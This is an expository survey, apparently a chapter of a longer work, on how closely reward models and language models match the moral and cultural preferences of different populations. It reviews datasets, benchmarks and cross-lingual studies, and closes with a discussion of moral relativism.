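Unlike the models on the two planets, no real reward model predicts a population's verdicts perfectly. Researchers have begun to measure how accurate real models are by comparing their scores with opinion surveys and with the choices of raters whose backgrounds are recorded. Most of these tests mix moral questions with ones about politics, religion and manners, so they measure moral agreement only roughly.

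### Whose opinions reward models match

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven open reward models with Americans who had answered 493 Pew Research Center survey questions and with the raters in PRISM, the international dataset of scored conversations in which Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings. For each question, Elle had the reward model score every possible answer and converted the scores into percentages, using the Bradley-Terry formula extended to more than two options. Elle then measured how well these percentages matched people's, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (identical).

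The match between the reward models and all PRISM raters together ranged from 0.73 for the worst model to 0.93 for the best. It varied much more by reward model than by demographic group, which fits Christian and colleagues' finding that a reward model's leanings depend partly on its base model.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because a model can score well without favoring any answer. Suppose 70% of people choose one of two answers. A reward model that gives both answers the same score predicts an even split, and its match on the measure used for PRISM is 0.83. A model that predicts that everyone will choose the popular answer gets only 0.59, although only this model has learned which answer most people prefer.

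The seven models mostly matched the same American groups best. People from the South with less formal education ranked near the top, while people with more extreme political views and members of some religious groups ranked near the bottom. This could reflect real leanings in the models, or it could be the same quirk of the measure, since a group whose members disagree gives evenly split answers, and a model that doesn't clearly favor any answer matches those by default.

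Elle also tested whether prompting the reward models to represent a particular group made them match it better. One prompt described a person from the group, another told the model to answer as a member, and a third gave the person's background as a survey question and answer. None of the prompts helped reliably. Their effects were tiny, and most models matched a group better without any prompt.

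### Following a stated profile

A one-line description may contain too little information. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave about 200 statements of a user's values to two trained reward models and four language models acting as judges, including GPT-4.1 mini.

Ghate and colleagues drew 18 value profiles from real respondents to the World Values Survey, which covers more than 100 countries. Researchers often summarise the survey's results on two scales. The first runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and national pride, to secular ones. The second runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which stress autonomy and quality of life. Ghate and colleagues combined each profile with 16 sets of style preferences, such as liking short, warm answers, to create 288 imaginary users.

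They then had GPT-4o write two answers to each of 24 prompts, such as "Do you consider family important?" The two answers leaned opposite ways on a related survey statement, and GPT-4o rewrote each one in all 16 styles. The model under test had to pick the answer that suited a given user.

When given no profile, all six models leaned towards secular answers and, more moderately, towards self-expression. They preferred answers that gave little importance to God or national pride. Only 29% of the roughly 94,000 survey respondents share this combination of secular and self-expression values, while 41% combine traditional with survival values.

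The best model picked the right answer about 75% of the time with the full profile, compared with 42% with no profile. With only the relevant statements, its accuracy rose above 99%. That last figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 got right when it had the relevant statements. Still, the gap suggests that the models' main difficulty is identifying which of 200 facts about a person are relevant to her question.

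In some pairs, one answer reflected the user's values in a style she disliked, and the other used her preferred style but reflected her values less. When the prompt didn't specify which mattered more, the models chose the answer in her preferred style about two times in three, an average gap of 33 percentage points. For one of the trained reward models, the gap was 47 points. A gap remained even when the profile contained four statements of each kind. A devout user who likes brief, warm answers would therefore tend to get a brief, warm answer that plays down religion.

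Some users might be happy with that, but nobody asked them. The researchers' rules determine which answer counts as right, and only the values in the profiles are real. The results measure how well a model follows a description of a person, which may differ from how well it predicts what the person would choose.

### Datasets that record who the rater is

Predicting real choices requires preference data that includes information about the raters. The two main public datasets of this kind are PRISM, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), and Community Alignment, from a Meta-led team's *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025).

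| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Where they come from | 75 countries of birth | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Typical number per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Several raters for the same prompt | No | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

PRISM's raters chose what to talk about with language models and were encouraged to discuss their values and controversial topics. They also described their backgrounds and beliefs. All spoke English, and the sample leans white, Western and educated.

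The ranking of the 21 language models in PRISM depended on who was rating. Mistral's 7B model rose seven places among raters from Africa, and a small Llama model fell seven places among raters from Asia. Some of this may be chance, because Kirk and colleagues also found that random samples of 100 people often disagreed about which model was best. When American raters saw the most popular model alongside three others, they gave it the top score at most 45% of the time.

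Zhang and colleagues first surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, using a representative sample from each. Each participant read 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each, three of which the researchers had selected to differ in values. In every country, substantial numbers of people fell into each of the four combinations of traditional or secular and survival or self-expression values. The 21 language models in the study varied far less. Nearly all their answers in English were secular and self-expressive, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

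This uniformity limits what preference data can record. In an example from the paper, a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every reply is secular, a devout rater has to pick one of them, and her choice looks just like a secular rater's.

When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained one with traditional values. Asking the model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. The researchers then tried to train models towards each of the four kinds of value, using GPT-4o to choose the answers that fitted it best. Training on PRISM's original answers hardly changed the models' values, although GPT-4o applied the same standard throughout. With the varied answers, the fine-tuned models beat the original models about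 70 to 90% of the time. Community Alignment uses varied answers for this reason.

### How far nationality predicts a choice

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Deepak and colleagues (2026) trained separate reward models for PRISM raters from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. A general reward model predicted 58.6% of these raters' choices on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Further training on raters from the relevant country raised this to 62.1%, and the best version of the researchers' method reached 63.4%.

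The gain of four or five points may overstate what nationality adds, because any further training on PRISM teaches a model about PRISM's conversations as well as about Chileans. Training on the same amount of data from another country would separate the two effects. But each country had few raters, and more data might reveal larger differences.

Countries can differ even when the gain is small. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another prefer the religious reply to the bereaved user. A model given both exact percentages will predict only 60% of individual choices correctly, because people within each country disagree. *PLURAL* (2026), a global dataset for value alignment, accordingly treats a culture's values as the tendency of a population, from which any individual may differ.

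Giving a model more facts about a rater does not necessarily improve its predictions. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026), five open language models tried to predict people's labels in five tasks. They did best when the prompt included one to three well-chosen facts about the rater, and worse when it included all the recorded facts. The models in EVALUESTEER had similar trouble with full profiles. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested decisions in which a user's personal preference conflicted with a local norm, and found that the outcome depended more on the language model's family than on the country.

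### The same questions about many countries

Language models can also estimate what people in a country think without any data on individual raters. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) tested 20 models against the World Values Survey in 55 countries and a Pew survey in 39. Each model had to recall a country's norms on a topic such as divorce, reason about whether people there would accept it, and give a score from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable).

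The best model, Claude 3 Opus, reached a correlation of 0.90 with the World Values Survey. Across all the models, the average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest of the world. Squared, these averages mean that the scores account for about 67% of the variation in the West and 37% elsewhere. These models are now old, and current ones may well do better.

The correlation here can be high even if the model captures little about how cultures differ, because the calculation pools topics as well as countries. People nearly everywhere condemn terrorism more than divorce. If differences between topics made up 80% of the variation in the survey, a model that predicted each topic's worldwide average for every country would reach a correlation of 0.89. A stricter test would check, one topic at a time, whether the model ranks the countries correctly.

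The errors on wife beating show that a model can sort right from wrong correctly while predicting survey answers poorly. The models gave it an average score of −0.87, but even the best group of models missed the survey results by 0.37 on average. Scores cannot go below −1, so countries that condemned it more strongly than the models did can account for at most about 0.13 of that error. Most of the error must come from countries whose survey averages were milder. Part of this mildness is artificial, because Mohammadi and colleagues counted missing answers as 0. The models' severity made their predictions less accurate, but few readers would want to correct that by making the models more tolerant of wife beating.

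### The same dilemma in another language

Mohammadi and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) found in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* that changing the language can change a model's own verdict. In one of their dilemmas, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. One model's verdict was against the parents when the story was in English and in their favor when it was in Chinese.

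Such a reversal could come from how the model reads Chinese or how it reasons in it. To separate the two, the researchers gave nine models stories in each language and told them to write their reasoning in either one, testing all four combinations. They used 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese dataset. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the language of the story shifted the share of condemning verdicts by 3.5 percentage points on average, and changing the language of reasoning shifted it by 7.2. The results on the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same.

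The models seemed to keep the same set of values. The features that made a verdict harsher or milder, such as harm or disloyalty, kept nearly the same order of importance in every combination, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. But the models condemned people more readily in some combinations than in others, and most were more lenient in Chinese.

Greater leniency in Chinese took most models further from the human answers, which suggests that they weren't adapting to Chinese culture. People condemned the narrator in 50% of the Chinese dilemmas, while the models did so in only about 30%. The human rate depends partly on how the researchers adapted the original multiple-choice questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The models also wrote much shorter reasoning in Chinese, which might explain some of the leniency. With only one pair of languages tested, it's unclear whether Chinese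 is special or whether any language other than English would have the same effect.

Li and colleagues leave open whether developers should aim for the same verdict in every language. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, propose that this depends on the issue. Native speakers of 14 languages labelled 4,750 answers to questions about public controversies. They first decided whether each issue was a matter of consensus, with a settled legal, scientific or ethical standard, or of pluralism, where reasonable views diverge. An acceptable answer has to uphold the standard on a consensus issue, and cover the main perspectives and respect local laws and sensitivities on a pluralist one.

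The ten leading language models in the study agreed with the native speakers' final labels 69 to 76% of the time when given only a general definition of appropriate values, and 74 to 83% of the time when given the labellers' checklist. Accuracy varied a lot between languages. Without the checklist, for instance, GPT-5.2 scored 83% in Spanish and 57% in Chinese. The checklist also made some models too strict. GPT-5.2 approved 92% of the acceptable answers without it and 37% with it.

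The distinction between consensus and pluralism is useful, but applying it takes a moral judgment. Chen and colleagues note that people in the United States may see a question about gay rights as one of individual freedom, while many people in Arab countries see it as one of traditional morality. Someone who calls the issue pluralist rejects both the view that gay people's rights are as settled as anyone else's and the view that the traditional code is binding. Each language had two labellers and a third to settle disagreements, which is a small group to decide where a culture's moral consensus lies.

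### Results that depend on the format

Some of these measurements may reflect the format of the test as much as the model. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five then-leading models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They varied the format in two ways that didn't change the meaning. They reversed the order of the options, so that a list started with "strongly disagree" instead of "strongly agree", and they asked for either an option's number or its text.

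On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, or about a third of a step on a four-point question. Changing the format often had a larger effect. Two researchers using different formats could therefore have placed the same model close to different countries.

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a study of how models value lives in different countries. The study had made models choose between outcomes such as saving ten people in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. Its main findings did not hold once the model could answer that it was indifferent. A forced choice can make a slight tendency to pick the first option look like a moral ranking of nationalities.

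Human raters are also sensitive to wording, as Ghafouri and colleagues found, so some instability is normal. But national averages differ so little that even a small effect of format can outweigh the differences between them. Khan and colleagues tested language models that answer questions in words, and a trained reward model might be steadier because it only scores the options. However, Elle's main results come from a single question format, so the comparison between groups needs to be repeated with other formats. The evidence for the secular lean is stronger, because Ghate and colleagues found it in models that choose between answers and Zhang and colleagues found it in what models write.

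### Varied raters, distributions and group labels

The most obvious remedy is to recruit more varied raters. Kirk and colleagues simulated this by letting different samples of PRISM raters choose a language model for everybody. Samples drawn only from men tended to pick models that other people liked less, and small samples made worse choices than large ones. But varied raters help little if the answers they compare are all alike. And if developers fit a single score to everyone's choices, that score ranks answers by their average win rate, even when the raters are varied.

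Developers can instead keep a distribution of scores for each answer. Suppose half the raters give the religious reply to the bereaved user 9 out of 10, the other half give it 1, and everyone gives a bland reply 5. Both replies average 5, but the distributions show that the religious one divides people. An assistant with access to them could ask the user whether she would find that reply comforting. The distribution doesn't determine what the assistant should do when it can't ask, or when raters disagree about how to treat somebody else.

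A third approach is to tell the reward model whom it is serving. Some methods learn a few typical outlooks and represent each user as a mixture of them, which lets the model adapt to a new person after a handful of choices. Oh and colleagues work with countries, and their method shows how a view about whose standard counts can enter through a formula. They compare each choice with the scores of a general reward model. If the general model agrees with the choice, they usually drop it from training as uninformative. If it disagrees, they give the choice a weight of

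*W* = exp((*r*₊ − *r*₋)/β)

where *r*₊ is the general model's score for the answer the rater chose, *r*₋ is its score for the answer she rejected, and β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β = 1, a choice that the general model opposes by half a point gets a weight of 0.61, and one that it opposes by three points gets 0.05. Mild disagreement with the mainstream thus counts about twelve times as much as strong disagreement.

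Oh and colleagues reason that a choice far from the consensus is more likely to be a mistake, though they say they do not assume the general model is correct. This makes sense for careless clicks, but a group's deepest moral disagreements with everyone else would also look like large errors, and the method would learn least from them. On the choices that set each country apart, the tuned version matched the country's raters only 29% of the time. A version trained on the disagreements at full weight matched them 63% of the time, but its accuracy on all choices dropped to 47%.

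*CRISP* (2026), a project on reward models for cultural propriety, gives the people who check its answers the name of the target culture and a statement of the relevant norm along with each answer. They can then judge whether the answer follows the norm, but someone else has decided that the norm represents the culture.

### When the label is right and the question remains

Suppose a woman has a job offer abroad, but her ailing father has asked her to stay and look after him. She asks an assistant what she should do. In country A, 80% of raters prefer the answer that tells her to stay, and in country B only 20% do. A reward model trained on equal numbers of raters from both countries, without country labels, predicts an even split and is off by 30 percentage points in each. With the rater's country as an input, it predicts the correct percentage for both.

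But the woman grew up in A and now lives in B, and her father is still in A. The model scores staying higher when the label is set to A, and taking the job higher when it is set to B. As with the frank and the tactful raters, more comparisons would not show which standard to use. Developers could ask raters whose standard should apply to her, but if most people in each country chose their own country's, the answer would depend on which country's raters the developers counted. The problem would remain even if she had never left A, since she might be one of the 20% there who think she is free to go.

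A relativist can reply that the model has missed nothing, because there is no fact about what she ought to do beyond what each group's standard implies. On this view, an assistant that reports both verdicts and which groups hold them has told her everything there is to know about the morality of her choice.

She still has to decide, and relativists disagree about which standard applies. Some think an act is right or wrong relative to the standards of the person who does it. On that view, her own group's standards settle the question, but she has ties to two groups. Others think a moral judgment is true or false relative to the standards of whoever makes it. On that view, her father can truly say that she ought to stay, her friends in B can truly say that she may go, and the assistant's developers have to choose whose judgment it will express.

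It is also hard to decide what counts as a group. Zhang and colleagues found every combination of values in every country they surveyed, so a relativist might prefer smaller groups, such as religious families in A's countryside. But if each user becomes a separate group, the right answer for each user is whatever fits the standards that user already holds, and an assistant trained this way could never tell users that their standards are mistaken. A relativist can avoid this by basing a group's standards on its shared practices and arguments rather than on its members' individual preferences. But then the 80% in A might be wrong about their own group's morality, and counting the choices made in each country would not be enough to show whether they are.
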